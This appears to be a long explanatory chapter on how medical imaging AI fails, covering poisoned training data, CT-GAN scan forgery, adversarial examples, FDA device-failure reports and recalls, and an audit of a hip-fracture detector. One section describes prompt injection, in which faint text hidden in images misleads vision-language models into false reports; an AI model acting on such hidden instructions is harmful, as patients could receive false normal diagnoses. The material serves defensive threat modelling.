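A clinic's fixed test images would expose a backdoor only if one of them happened to contain the trigger. It is safer to control who can change the training data and record each change. A recent flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images, illustrates the risk. According to *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026), a post by the security company Suriq, anyone who could reach the server could write files to it without logging in. Suriq also reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity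 agency, had listed the flaw among those that attackers already exploit, but does not report any altered labels or images.

### Hidden instructions in images

Vision-language models can read text in an image but do not reliably distinguish it from the user's instructions. An attacker can exploit this by adding text too small or faint for a person to notice. Researchers call this attack prompt injection.

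In 2025, Clusmann and colleagues published an experiment on cancer images with four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Reka Core. They tried 594 times to mislead the models with inserted instructions, and all four were susceptible. The attacks did not require access to the models' weights, and some succeeded with text that people would not readily notice. All four models are now old, so the results do not show how often the attack would succeed against current ones.

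The anatomy stays intact in this attack too, so a radiologist who reads the original image can catch the error. As with missing images, a false normal report is the most dangerous result. A filter that rejects every image with writing on it would be impractical, because many ultrasound images and X-rays carry measurements, side markers or the patient's name.

### Why the occurrence score no longer works

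The occurrence score (O) suits failures that happen by chance at a rate a team can estimate. An attacker instead chooses the patient and the moment, and looks for inputs on which the model fails, so a model that errs on one in 20,000 ordinary scans may err on every scan the attacker prepares.

Mercolli and colleagues gave the non-robust model an O of 3 on the assumption that nobody attacks it, although their fault tree lists adversarial attacks among the causes of faulty input. If a team added CT-GAN to the table, it could score severity as 8 and lack of detectability as 10, since the radiologists missed 90% of the removals. The RPN would then range from 80 with an O of 1 to 800 with an O of 10. The experiment gives no basis for choosing O, so the ranking would depend on a guess.

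Multiplying probabilities along the fault tree fails for the same reason. A second check seems very valuable on the genuine scans with cancer, where the radiologists missed 3% and the model missed none. But on scans with removed nodules, the attacker defeated both checks with the same change, and the radiologists missed 90% and the model 87%.

The team therefore needs a threat model that covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. Mercolli and colleagues think that it should be part of the official scope of a medical device. They also want the clinic's threat model to cover the whole workflow, because an attacker is free to choose the weakest step. For the four attacks in this section, it might look like this:

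| Attack | Goal | Required knowledge | Required access | Would a careful reader of the original image catch the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged anatomy (CT-GAN) | Wrong diagnosis for a patient | None about the hospital's AI | Scans before anyone reads them | Rarely |
| Adversarial example | Wrong AI output | The model's weights, or a similar model | Images on their way to the AI | Usually |
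| Poisoned training data | Lasting or hidden fault in the model | How the developers collect data | Training images or labels | Usually |
| Hidden instruction | Misleading report | That the product uses a vision-language model | Any image the model will read | Usually |

The clinic can then ask whether anyone could meet the conditions in each row and how much it would cost to prevent that. The answers can change suddenly, even without any known attacks. For example, if a vendor announces a flaw that lets outsiders alter scans, the entry in the access column changes.

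### Are such attacks realistic in hospitals?

Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet, and cite a report that insiders cause 56% of cyberattacks in healthcare. They also list many possible motives, including forcing a politician to resign, research fraud, and murder. An extortionist could alter a few scans and demand money to reveal which ones.

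Flaws that would allow tampering are still being found. SecurityWeek reports that older versions of Orthanc, a free image server, did not require a password by default when remote access was on. It also reports that CISA warned an attacker could modify records. According to the FDA's notice on GE HealthCare's Centricity Universal Viewer, the software could expose login details on a workstation, which might let an unauthorised person manipulate data. GE told customers about this flaw in January 2026.

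A similar case followed in November 2026. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*, describes a flaw in Intelerad's image archive that lets attackers take over an administrator's session, alter or delete studies and lock out legitimate users. Intelerad reportedly told hospitals to restrict access while it worked on a patch. Yesil describes the threat as immediate but reports that the FDA made a more moderate assessment, putting the recall in Class 2, its middle category, which covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm or have only a remote chance of causing serious harm. The post is a brief secondary account that omits the recall number and affected versions, so hospitals should rely on the FDA's notice for those details.

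None of these reports describes a forged scan that reached a patient. According to *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall* (Iversen, 2026), GE said that exploiting the flaw in its viewer required physical access to the workstation and that it knew of no unauthorised access to patient data. Murphy's *GE HealthCare recalls certain CT systems due to 'security vulnerability'* describes another GE recall, which affected about 200 CT systems and was also not linked to any reported breach. The absence of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because a successful forgery would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis.

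A stronger reason for doubt is that attackers have easier options. A criminal who controls the archive can lock it and demand a ransom, and someone who wants to harm a patient could delete the scan or change the written report. Insurance fraud seems the most plausible use of forged anatomy, because the patient cooperates and may bring the scan to the clinic on a disc.

Mercolli and colleagues value adversarial examples mainly as a worst-case test, which they consider useful even if an attack is out of the question. The test can reveal that a model depends on details no radiologist would use, but it reveals little about accidental failures. In the simple model above, random noise had about one five-hundredth of the effect of an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Finding adversarial examples therefore gives a clinic no reason to raise O for ordinary scans. The accidental shifts in breast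 screening, however, did far more damage than random noise would.

### Signed images

A digital signature protects the scan itself. The scanner computes a code from the pixels using a secret key, and the viewing software checks this code with a matching public key. If anyone changes even one pixel in between, the check fails. Mirsky and colleagues consider this the best way to detect their attack. The DICOM standard already allows signatures, and some archive vendors offered them in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital use them.

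A signature would catch forged anatomy, adversarial perturbations or hidden text added after the scan. It wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the scanner's computer, because the scanner would then sign the forgery. It also wouldn't reveal that a study had been deleted. To notice that, the hospital would have to compare the archive with the scanner's list of examinations.

Legitimate software also changes pixels, for example when it resizes slices for a model, so the AI server should check the signature before preprocessing. Some older scanners cannot sign images, and a hospital that accepts unsigned scans from them gives an attacker a way around the check.

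Digital watermarks are an alternative. Tampering disrupts these faint patterns in the image, so they can also show where a change occurred. However, they add noise that could interfere with the diagnosis, and Mirsky and colleagues found no medical product that used them.

### Access control

Encrypted connections, passwords and timely updates make all four attacks harder. Because they also protect against ransomware and data theft, a hospital can justify them without knowing how likely a forged scan is. They should therefore come first, even though signatures are better at detecting a forgery.

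Access control does little to stop an insider who is allowed to edit studies. It also fails if an attacker takes over an administrator's session, as in the flaw that Yesil describes, because the system treats the attacker as the administrator. A signature would still expose an altered scan in that case if the signing key is stored elsewhere.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the model itself more resistant to small perturbations. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the loss. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

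θ̂ = arg min_θ max_{δ ∈ Δ} C(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Δ is the set of allowed perturbations, for example all those that change no pixel by more than ε. For each training image x, the software searches Δ for the perturbation δ that causes the largest loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. If the search takes ten steps, training requires roughly ten times as much computation.

The method can also lower accuracy on ordinary images, according to research that Mercolli and colleagues cite. A diagnostic model that uses it could miss more tumours in routine use, even if it is never attacked. The method protects only against perturbations in Δ, and Mercolli and colleagues note that researchers often find blind spots in new defences soon after publication.

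Adversarial training does not help against CT-GAN. A model that reports cancer in a scan with a forged nodule has interpreted the pixels correctly, so training has no error to correct. Adversarial training probably would not have prevented the failures in Aberdeen either, because a change in image sharpness can alter many pixels by more than a typical ε.

Clinics usually can't train a commercial model themselves, but they can ask the vendor which perturbations the training covered, and how many tumours the model finds on unaltered images when trained with and without them.

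## Device failures reported to the US Food and Drug Administration

Experiments show how a model reacts to a particular fault, but not which faults patients encounter. One of the fullest public records of such faults is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's database of device failure reports. In principle, these reports could replace some of the expert guesses in a table like the one from Bern.

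Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report events in which a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that could contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. Patients and clinicians can report voluntarily.

### 266 events with machine-learning devices

In 2023, researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney published a systematic analysis of the reports on machine-learning devices. They compiled a list of 508 devices that earlier publications had described as AI and searched the FDA's MAUDE database for reports received between January 2015 and October 2021. They then excluded every device they could not confirm used machine learning. This left 266 events involving 25 devices, most of which process images. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports.

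The team read each report and assigned it one main problem:

| Main problem | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No data captured | 203 | 76% |
| Faulty data captured | 15 | 6% |
| Algorithm error | 25 | 9% |
| Wrong settings, calibration or positioning by the user | 11 | 4% |
| Use against the device's instructions | 7 | 3% |

The remaining five were mostly other software faults.

The first two rows add up to 218 of the 266 events, or 82%, which the team describes as problems with data input. In 203 of the 218, the device captured no data, so the AI had nothing to analyze. Most of these were machine breakdowns. For example, the arm that carries the X-ray tube moved by itself, a compression plate came loose, a part overheated, or the scan stopped halfway. The 82% figure therefore doesn't show that AI usually fails because it receives bad images. A single model of mammography machine accounted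 for 184 of the 266 events.

Without that machine, input problems make up at least 34 of the remaining 82 events (41%). This assumes that all 184 of its events were input problems (218 − 184 = 34). If some were not, the share among the other devices is higher. Algorithm errors make up at most 25 of the 82 (30%), compared with 9% of the full sample. One unreliable product can therefore greatly change the apparent causes of AI failures.

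Of the 43 events with actual harm, 23 exposed patients to additional X-rays, mostly because a scan had failed and staff had to repeat it. The Bern table has no row for this harm because Mercolli and colleagues left out scanner operation.

### Why use problems appear more harmful

Only 18 of the events (7%) were use problems, but 10 of these (56%) harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%). Use problems were about four times as likely to harm a patient (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The mammography machine doesn't explain the difference, because 26 of its 184 events (14%) involved harm, about the same share as for device problems overall.

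The reporting rules may partly explain the ratio. A manufacturer has to report a dangerous malfunction even if the patient is unharmed, but someone who picks a wrong setting has little reason to report it unless the patient gets hurt. The database is probably missing many harmless use errors, so a typical use error may be less dangerous than the ratio suggests.

Six of the use problems involved an over-the-counter heart monitor that detects irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. One was a complaint about its labelling. In the other five, people used the monitor during a heart attack and got the result "normal sinus rhythm". One of these people delayed seeking help, and another may have. The result may well have been correct, because the rhythm can remain normal during a heart attack. The Bern table's D of 3 for improper inputs would be too low here, because the output looked fine and the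 danger came from using it to check for a heart attack, which the device was not designed to detect.

### Two missed diagnoses

Fractional flow reserve is the blood pressure beyond a narrowing in a coronary artery divided by the pressure before it. Doctors usually consider a value of 0.80 or less a sign that the narrowing restricts blood flow. Software can estimate the value from a CT scan, which spares some patients an invasive measurement.

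In one of the 25 algorithm errors, such software gave values of 0.83 and 0.92, indicating no significant restriction, for a patient who had had a heart attack. A second analysis gave less than 0.50 and 0.74. The patient had an emergency procedure on the arteries, but it is unclear whether the first result affected the treatment.

It is also unclear what went wrong. The Macquarie team explains that in this product machine learning only extracts the shape of the arteries, and a physics model then calculates the flow. Advisers to NICE, which assesses medical technologies for the health service in England, questioned whether the results of HeartFlow's coronary-flow product were reproducible, because a human case analyst also takes part in the modelling.

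*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a HeartFlow case from January 2019. A patient with a negative result later developed serious chest pain, and doctors then discovered that the result had been a false negative. This may be the same patient as in the Macquarie analysis. HeartFlow investigated and blamed its analyst rather than the software. A report of a wrong value from an AI product therefore does not prove that the model was wrong.

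The other missed diagnosis was a severe leak in a heart valve. Ultrasound can show blood flowing the wrong way through a valve, but the operator had set up their own imaging presets instead of using the manufacturer's, and the leak did not show. Treatment came late, and the patient died. Nobody could determine how much the delay had contributed to the death.

The Macquarie team classified this as a use problem. In the Bern table, it would be an improper input if the presets were unsuitable, but it could count as a lack of robustness if a competent operator might reasonably choose them. The signal may also have been absent from the image, in which case the machine-learning component had no role in the death.

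### Different searches, different culprits

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* covers 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 63% of them, and neither makes nor reads medical images. One identifies bacteria and other microorganisms in patient samples (319 reports), and the other is a blood glucose meter that works with a phone (275). In the paper's table, the four product categories with the most reports account for 776 of the 943 (82%), which contradicts Babic and colleagues' statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%.

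HeartFlow's category ranks third in that table with 101 events, although the mammography machine's 184 events would have put it third. The Macquarie team had found only two events with coronary-flow software, and it excluded glucose meters because it saw no evidence that they used machine learning. The two teams' study periods overlap by almost seven years, so the difference probably comes mainly from how they searched and what they counted as AI.

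*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives another count, 489 events for 36 of 691 devices. The other 655 had no reports, possibly because they worked well, few hospitals used them, or nobody noticed or reported their failures.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. Babic and colleagues mention a remote monitoring system with only two reports, both about its failure to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients. The two people who died in their data had both used the glucose meter, but the details did not suggest that the meter was responsible for either death. All 943 reports also omit the location of the event, and 32% omit its date.

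### Reports that manufacturers dispute

Reuters examined more recent reports in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (2026), published by Tuoi Tre News. Between 2021 and October 2025, the FDA received at least 1,401 reports on devices from its list of AI products. Only 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. This again suggests that most failures of AI devices have little to do with the AI, or at least that the people who report them don't make the connection.

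One report, from June 2025, concerned Sonio Detect, a program that helps analyse ultrasound images of fetuses. It alleged that the algorithm was faulty and attached labels to the wrong body parts, but did not mention harm to any patient. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, replied that the report did not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had not requested any action. Neither the report nor the reply includes the number of images affected, so an outsider can't tell whether this was a systematic fault or a few errors of the kind any such program makes.

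According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's implanted heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed, and had told the FDA that users were confused in some cases. The company has access to the recordings and may be right, but it has an interest in clearing its device and declined to explain each incident fully.

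The most serious allegations concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In TruDi's first three years or so, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the manufacturer added machine learning in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. By November 2025, at least ten people had reportedly been injured. Two patients who had strokes have sued. Integra LifeSciences, the current owner, says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

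The number of reports per year rose roughly ninefold. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the risk per operation did not change. If usage stayed the same, either the system became much more dangerous or users became more willing to report failures. The database does not contain the number of operations, so it is not enough to determine which of these happened.

### What recalls add

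A recall is better evidence of a real defect than a single report, because the manufacturer has to give the FDA a reason for it. The manufacturer may correct the product instead of removing it from the market. It can also issue a recall when no injury is known, as Intelerad did for a security flaw in its image archive.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) to 182 recalls. Each pairing of a recall with a device counted separately, so a fault that affected several products counted several times. The manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to delays or loss of function, 14 to physical hazards and 13 to biochemical hazards.

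Diagnostic and measurement errors account for 60% here, a far larger share than algorithm errors have in the Macquarie analysis. One reason may be that a software fault affects every copy, while a broken arm on one mammography machine calls for a repair. But "diagnostic or measurement error" describes the result, which a faulty sensor can cause as easily as a faulty model.

Lee and colleagues also found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the figure for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k). This route requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, usually without testing it on patients. The comparison is somewhat biased against the AI devices because many of them were new, and a device that has been on sale for only a year can only have had early recalls.

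Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the raw figures for 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% for those without one. After adjustment, the difference was smaller and uncertain. Devices with missing information on such studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall hazard of devices with a study, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.84 to 3.52.

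Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone software, the group that includes many image-reading models. Standalone software has fewer parts that can break, and its failures may also be harder to notice.

Ren and colleagues combined MAUDE reports with safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries. Among the 43 recalled devices, 12 had reports or notices about how people used them, 11 about the software and 10 about the output. These counts don't show whether the problems led to the recalls, so they don't support the paper's claim that use-related problems triggered recalls most often.

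Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had neither an FDA report nor a European safety notice. Ren and colleagues matched the records by company and product name, so they may have missed some matches. Even so, anyone who searched only the reports and notices would have found no problem with about half of the devices that had a defect serious enough for a recall.

Chen, Teng and colleagues, in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, compared the root causes of 162 AI recalls with those of other 510(k) recalls. These are some of the FDA's categories:

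| Root cause | All other 510(k) devices | Software-related devices | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 7% | 32% | 42% |
| Still under investigation by the company | 9% | 6% | 23% |
| Device design | 14% | 15% | 8% |
| Faulty material or component | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Use error | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Use errors account for only two of the 162 AI recalls, although use problems were the most common type of problem among the recalled devices in the other study. These results are compatible because companies don't usually recall a product for a user's mistake, even a common one. They may also classify a confusing screen as a software design problem rather than a use error.

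The high share of open investigations is consistent with companies finding it harder to explain the failures of AI products, but newer recalls are also more likely to be unresolved. "Software design" could mean an ordinary programming error, a badly chosen threshold or a model that learned the wrong thing. None of the FDA's 42 root-cause categories refers to training data or distribution shift. The closest, "software in the use environment", has no AI recalls.

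### What the records can show about the three causes

A failure appears in MAUDE only if someone notices it, connects it with the device and reports it. Suppose scanners break down 1,000 times and a model misses 1,000 tumours without showing an error. If staff notice 99% of the breakdowns, always attribute them to the scanner and report one in ten, MAUDE receives 99 reports. If someone later notices 5% of the missed tumours, attributes a fifth of those to the model and again reports one in ten, MAUDE receives one report. Judged by report counts, breakdowns would look 99 times as common as missed tumours, although both occurred equally often.

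This filter affects the three causes differently. Hardware faults are well represented, but they are mainly in the scanner, not in the computer that runs the model. Nobody would have a reason to report a changed bit in a GPU that slightly lowered every score. The database therefore confirms that people notice obvious failures, but it does not help estimate how often silent ones occur.

Failures of non-robust models are the most underrepresented in these reports. A radiologist who misses a tumour that the model also missed usually finds out months later, if at all, and may not remember what the model had marked. An error that is normal for the product also does not count as a malfunction. The Macquarie team found 25 algorithm errors among 25 devices in nearly seven years of American reports. With its new thresholds, the breast-screening AI in Aberdeen would have failed to flag 26 of 303 cancers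 at a single screening service. That figure comes from running the AI on stored images with known diagnoses, which reveals every miss without anyone having to file a report.

Babic and colleagues add that some failures exist only at the group level. If a model gives 100 patients an 80% probability of disease and only 30 have it, the model is badly calibrated. But this can't be shown from any single patient, because even with a well-calibrated model, one in five patients with that result should be healthy. The jump in Aberdeen's recall rate was a group-level failure, because each extra false alarm looked like any other.

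Improper inputs, one of the three causes, were involved in 15 events. They included images with artefacts, images with parts cut off, and scans in which known lesions or contrast agent were barely visible. Staff could recognise the problem in these scans because they knew what should be visible. If the lesion had been new, the same poor image might have been read as normal and the event never reported to the FDA.

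Even with perfect reporting, MAUDE could not provide an occurrence score (O), because O is a rate and MAUDE does not record how many times a device was used. Ten reports would mean an O of 1 if a model had read a million scans (0.001%), but an O of 8 if it had read 1,000 (1%). MAUDE cannot provide a detection score (D) either, because D depends on the number of failures that nobody noticed.

The reports are more useful for listing failure modes than for scoring them. A team that reads them before an FMEA may find events it would not have thought of. In one, a user working on a laptop with a small screen accidentally moved the target of a patient's radiotherapy, and the later review of the plan missed the mistake. The reports also give examples of how a failure can harm a patient, which helps the team score severity.

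### Proposals for better records

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report quarterly to the FDA if they have substantially changed a model's training data or the conditions in which customers use it. The reports could also include the model's performance in different groups of patients and tests of whether similar patients get similar results. Such reports would cover problems that are not malfunctions. But a manufacturer can only report changes it knows about, and in Aberdeen the change was a routine upgrade to another company's machine. Babic and colleagues acknowledge this limit and want manufacturers to monitor for such changes. They also propose independent investigations of deaths and serious injuries, which would reduce reliance on a company's account of its own product.

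Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA intervene earlier, either by requiring prospective evaluation before clearance or by granting clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. The advantage of an expiry date is that a product without this data would lose its clearance, whereas at present a product with no reports can stay on the market.

Ren and colleagues call for a unified surveillance system. Their data support this, since only 16 of the 77 devices with an FDA report or a European notice had both. The FDA is merging its own databases and announced in March 2026 that a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), would replace MAUDE in May. According to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, the platform is also meant to make reporting more consistent. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan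 Lewis, described the launch before the device data had been added to the platform. It advises companies to expect more questions once outsiders can search the reports easily. Better search tools and complete forms would have saved researchers much work, but they can't add failures that nobody reported.

The FDA also needs people who can interpret the reports. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit had left or been laid off since early 2025. A government spokesperson said that the agency applied the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and was still recruiting.

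Clinical trials can provide failure rates, which FDA reports alone cannot, because researchers know how many patients took part and can compare the AI's outputs with the final diagnoses. In *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Kale, Hogg and colleagues (2024) planned to collect errors and harms from randomised trials of medical AI. They had identified 423 candidates for full review, but their preliminary searches suggested that many trials did not mention adverse events.

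A hospital can create its own small record without waiting for regulators. The Mayo Clinic's monitoring, for example, already counts how often each model runs. If a hospital also checks a random sample of outputs against later diagnoses, including outputs nobody complained about, it can estimate how often the model fails and how many of those failures its staff noticed.

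## An error audit of a hip-fracture detector

An error audit runs a model on images with known diagnoses and examines the cases it got wrong, so it does not depend on anyone reporting a failure. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure adapted from Raji and colleagues' 2020 framework for organisations checking their own AI. The paper's running example is a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays, which outperformed radiologists but missed a fracture that people would consider easy to see.

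### The steps of the audit

In the scoping step, the auditors write down what the model is for and what it should improve. The hip-fracture detector looks for breaks near the top of the thighbone. A positive result would lead to admission under the orthopaedic team, so the intended benefits include faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. The auditors also name any outcome so severe that it should never happen, as hospitals do with surgery on the wrong limb.

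The mapping step is a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Auditors trace the data through the model and the patient through the hospital, and list what could go wrong along the way. The hip-fracture team scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. They left out detectability because staff could not easily detect most of the errors, so nearly every risk would have had the same detectability score. Liu and colleagues use the risk priority number (RPN) only to decide which risks need attention first, and warn against treating any value as a safe limit.

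The team's occurrence scale is based on failures per unit of time, with a 4 meaning several a day and a 1 meaning at most one in six months. The scores therefore depend on how busy the hospital is. The Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, which supplied the X-rays, took about 34,700 frontal pelvic X-rays in 11 years, or roughly 1,580 every six months. At that volume, a failure rate of one in 1,580 (0.06%) scores 1 on the team's scale but 3 or 4 on Task Group 100's.

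The auditors then collect artefacts, the materials they need for testing. These include images with confirmed diagnoses, the model's outputs, a description of the training data and the results of earlier evaluations. Outside auditors rarely get the model's code, but Liu and colleagues think that submitting new images and receiving the outputs is nearly as useful as having the code. Access to the training images is a low priority, because a network can make almost no errors on them and still do badly in a clinic.

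The testing stage differs most from an ordinary FMEA. In error analysis, a clinician looks for patterns in the false alarms and missed cases, which can reveal failure modes that nobody thought of during mapping. The auditors also measure performance separately for subgroups, such as older patients or those with a particular type of fracture. In adversarial testing, they change an image, for example by altering a side marker, and check whether the output changes. The hip-fracture audit used error analysis and subgroup tests.

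In the reflection step, the auditors decide what to do about the failures. A developer can retrain the model, change its threshold or narrow its intended use. A clinic can add a human check, exclude certain patients or stop using the model. Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum performance below which the clinic withdraws the model immediately. The auditors then write a report and plan the next audit with the same scoring scale so that they can compare results.

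### The detector's accuracy

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) describes the detector and its audit. The developers had trained the network on 45,786 images of single hips, 11% of which showed a fracture. The team tested it on another 4,577 images from emergency patients, including 640 fractures, 91% of which had been confirmed by surgery. To compare the detector with doctors, they randomly selected 200 images with a fracture and 200 without.

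Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read the 400 images. Their combined AUC was 0.969, and the model's was 0.994. The model had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%, while the radiologists' best results were 94.5% and 97.5%.

The scoring probably exaggerated the model's lead over the radiologists. Radiologists could answer "likely fracture, needs further imaging", which the main analysis counted as not finding a fracture. When the team counted it as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985 (95% confidence interval 0.958 to 1.000), and this interval includes the model's result. The radiologists also had no clinical information from the referral.

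The team then tested the model on 81 images from Stanford, 40 of them with a fracture. The AUC was still 0.980, but at the original threshold of 0.62 the sensitivity fell to 75%, so the model missed ten fractures. The scores had shifted downward, which was the dangerous direction in the breast-screening examples. To raise the sensitivity above 95% again, the team had to lower the threshold to 0.0001, which reduced the specificity from 100% to 87.8%.

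### What the ten errors had in common

In the 400 images from Adelaide, the model missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm. The planned subgroup tests had shown little sign of a problem. The AUC was at least 0.96 in every subgroup, whether defined by age, sex, fracture location or displacement (how far the broken pieces have moved apart).

A radiologist then looked at all ten errors and noticed that abnormal bones were unusually common among them. The team searched the 400 images and found six that showed either Paget's disease, which changes the structure of bone, or a severely deformed femoral head, the ball of the hip joint. The model was wrong on three of the six, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. Two of these errors were missed fractures, and the third was the model's only false alarm.

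With only six cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. Coincidence is still unlikely, because if the ten errors had been spread at random over the 400 images, three or more would fall in a particular group of six only about once in 4,600 tries. However, the radiologist picked out this group after seeing the errors and could have noticed many other patterns instead, so the evidence is weaker than if the group had been chosen in advance. Liu and colleagues advise confirming such findings in a larger sample.

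The audit examined only the ten errors from the comparison with radiologists, but the team already had a larger sample. The model's sensitivity and specificity on all 4,577 test images imply about 35 missed fractures and 35 false alarms. If abnormal bones are as common in the remaining images as in the comparison set, those images would include about 60 more hips with abnormal bones. Labelling them would take a radiologist some time, but it would show much more clearly whether the model should be used on patients with abnormal bones.

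The model also missed a fracture whose pieces had moved far apart, a surprising failure that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call an "inhuman" error. Their heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, tended to concentrate on the inner edge of the femoral neck, just below the ball of the joint. Radiologists look there too, because the edge forms part of a smooth curve called Shenton's line, which a fracture often interrupts. In the missed case, the outer edge was clearly broken, but the displaced pieces happened to form a plausible curve on the inner side, which may be why the model classified the hip as intact.

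One case is not enough to confirm that explanation, and heat maps are weak evidence. A paper included in Oakden-Rayner's *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021) cites experiments in which even untrained networks produced reassuring maps.

The subgroup results by displacement could not reveal this miss because they used the AUC, which depends on how the model ranks cases and not on the threshold. The AUC rounded to 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. Auditors should therefore also report each subgroup's sensitivity at the threshold the clinic will use.

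### Hidden stratification

A label such as "fracture" covers injuries that look different and may need different treatment. If the test data don't distinguish these types, nobody can tell whether the model does badly on one of them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019).

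Overall sensitivity is an average in which each type counts in proportion to its share of the cases, so a rare type has little effect on it. Suppose a test set has 1,000 fractures, 20 of them of a rare type:

| Fractures | Number | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common types | 980 | 980 | 0 | 100% |
| Rare type | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 99% |

The model misses 10 of the 20 rare fractures, but this lowers overall sensitivity by only one percentage point. Even if it missed all 20, overall sensitivity would still be 98%.

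A smaller test could not detect such a drop. A test with 200 fractures, as in the comparison with radiologists, would be expected to include four of the rare type and two misses. Oakden-Rayner reported a 95% confidence interval of 91.8% to 97.9% for the detector's sensitivity, so a difference of one point could not be distinguished from random variation.

The 2019 paper found differences of this kind in the detector. A radiologist labelled 643 fractures by location and appearance, and the model's overall sensitivity was 98.1%. (The 2022 study reports a lower figure, possibly because it used a different threshold.) Sensitivity was 90.0% for subtle fractures and 91.1% for cervical fractures, which run through the femoral neck. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but about seven of the 12 misses.

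The paper's more worrying example is a model that detects a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, and 80% of the test X-rays with a collapsed lung showed one. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain but only 0.77 for those without, apparently because it used the drain as a shortcut. The overall AUC of 0.87 therefore overstated how well the model worked for the patients who most needed it. Patients with a drain were already being treated, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

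The label can also hide a difference that has little clinical importance. A model that classified upper-limb X-rays as normal or abnormal did much worse on degenerative joint disease (AUC 0.76) than on images with metal hardware (0.98). Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider this gap unlikely to harm patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. The size of a gap is therefore not enough to decide which subgroup to investigate first, and the severity scores from the FMEA can help.

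### How many cases without a failure are enough?

Suppose auditors test a model on n cases of some type and it gets all of them right. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability is still 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 30 cases and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%.

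For very small groups, the exact formula is better. The comparison with radiologists included only six subtrochanteric fractures, which lie just below the hip's bony prominences. Even a model that found all six might miss up to 39% of such fractures in use.

The Bern table gives the non-robust model an occurrence score (O) of 3, which means a failure rate of 0.05%. By the same rule, showing that a model is at least this reliable would take 6,000 cases without a failure. The hip-fracture detector missed about 35 fractures in 4,577 images, a failure rate of about 0.8%. That is an O of 7 on Task Group 100's scale, even though the detector's AUC was higher than the radiologists'.

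The rule applies only if the test cases resemble those in the clinic and are independent of each other, so five X-rays of the same hip would not count as five independent cases.

### Failures that an audit cannot find

An audit can't reveal how a model handles a type of case that is missing from the test images. If one patient in 1,000 has a certain deformity, auditors need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one who has it. A single case may expose a serious failure, but it can't establish how common the failure is.

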